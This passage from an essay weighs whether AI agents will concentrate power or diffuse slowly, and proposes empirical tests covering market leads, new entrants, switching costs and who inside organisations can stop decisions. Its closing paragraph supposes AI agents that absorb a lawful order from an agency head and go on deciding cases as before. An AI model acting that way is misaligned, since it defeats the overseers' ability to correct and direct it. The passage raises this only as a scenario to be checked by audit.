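Many of these arguments assume that agents will replace people almost everywhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change, which will be slower. AI may find new drugs sooner, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

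They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier agents. This is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, because that estimate covers well-defined tasks.

A slower pace favours the sceptic because it gives competitors, regulators and voters more time, though they may not use it well. Kapoor and colleagues write that institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Slow change could even help large firms if they can reorganise sooner than small ones.

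They also criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Proposals to reserve jobs for people have to answer this objection. The case is stronger for jobs in which a person can check power, such as an officer who can refuse to make an illegal arrest, than for jobs such as copying data between forms, where keeping a person mostly adds delay.

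### Tests that could separate the two readings

Both sides can explain a rich AI company or a closed grocery shop. They expect different things over a longer period.

| Test | Expected under ordinary competition | Expected if power is concentrating |
|---|---|---|
| Do leads persist? | Rivals catch up and leaders change | The same firms and states stay ahead or pull further away |
| Does entry still work? | New firms win customers and prices fall | New firms fail, sell out or depend on the leaders |
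| Can losers leave or vote? | People can switch, and elections change policy | Switching is too costly, and policy stays the same whoever wins |
| Does control narrow inside organisations? | Many people can still stop or change a decision | A few people write the instructions and nobody else can stop them |

A single long lead is little evidence that competition has changed. If a market leader has a 20% chance of losing its position each year, about one leader in nine will still last ten years. If the chance falls to 5%, about six in ten will. Across 40 markets, about 4 leaders would last ten years at the higher rate and 24 at the lower. Researchers would have to compare markets where agents do much of the work with similar markets where they don't, because leads can also last longer for reasons unrelated to AI.

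Researchers could test entry by counting the new firms that reach 5% of a market and remain independent for five years. The number of start-ups alone is a poor measure, since many never hire anyone and others sell to a larger rival. A new firm that rents its agents from a competitor isn't fully independent. Researchers should also check whether prices fall after a firm enters, because adding a third seller raised prices in one of the pricing experiments. Independent newcomers and falling prices would support the sceptic's view.

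A ministry can test whether it could leave its supplier by switching to the backup for a day. If claims pile up, the ministry can't change supplier in practice, even though it has the right to. For growers, researchers could count how many of those who lose a contract find another buyer at a similar price within a season. To test whether voters still have power, they could compare how often the law matches what most voters want before and after agents become common. They would need to use issues on which most voters disagree with the largest companies, because issues on which both agree don't show who has power.

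Power can concentrate even when competitors often overtake one another. A country could have a new richest company every five years, each with fewer employees who could object to its decisions. Evidence of strong competition between organisations is therefore not enough without evidence about control inside them. Auditors could count how many people are able to stop a given decision and how often someone overrules an agent, and check what happened to the last official who refused an order. A fall in either count would support the concentration argument even in a competitive market, although some of the lost objections may only have caused delay.

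A similar audit could help decide between Davidson and Kulveit. A few months after the head of an agency orders a lawful change in how its agents decide cases, auditors would check a sample of decisions. If the decisions have changed as ordered, the head still has power, but if the agents have taken in the order and still decide cases as they did before, even the head has lost it.
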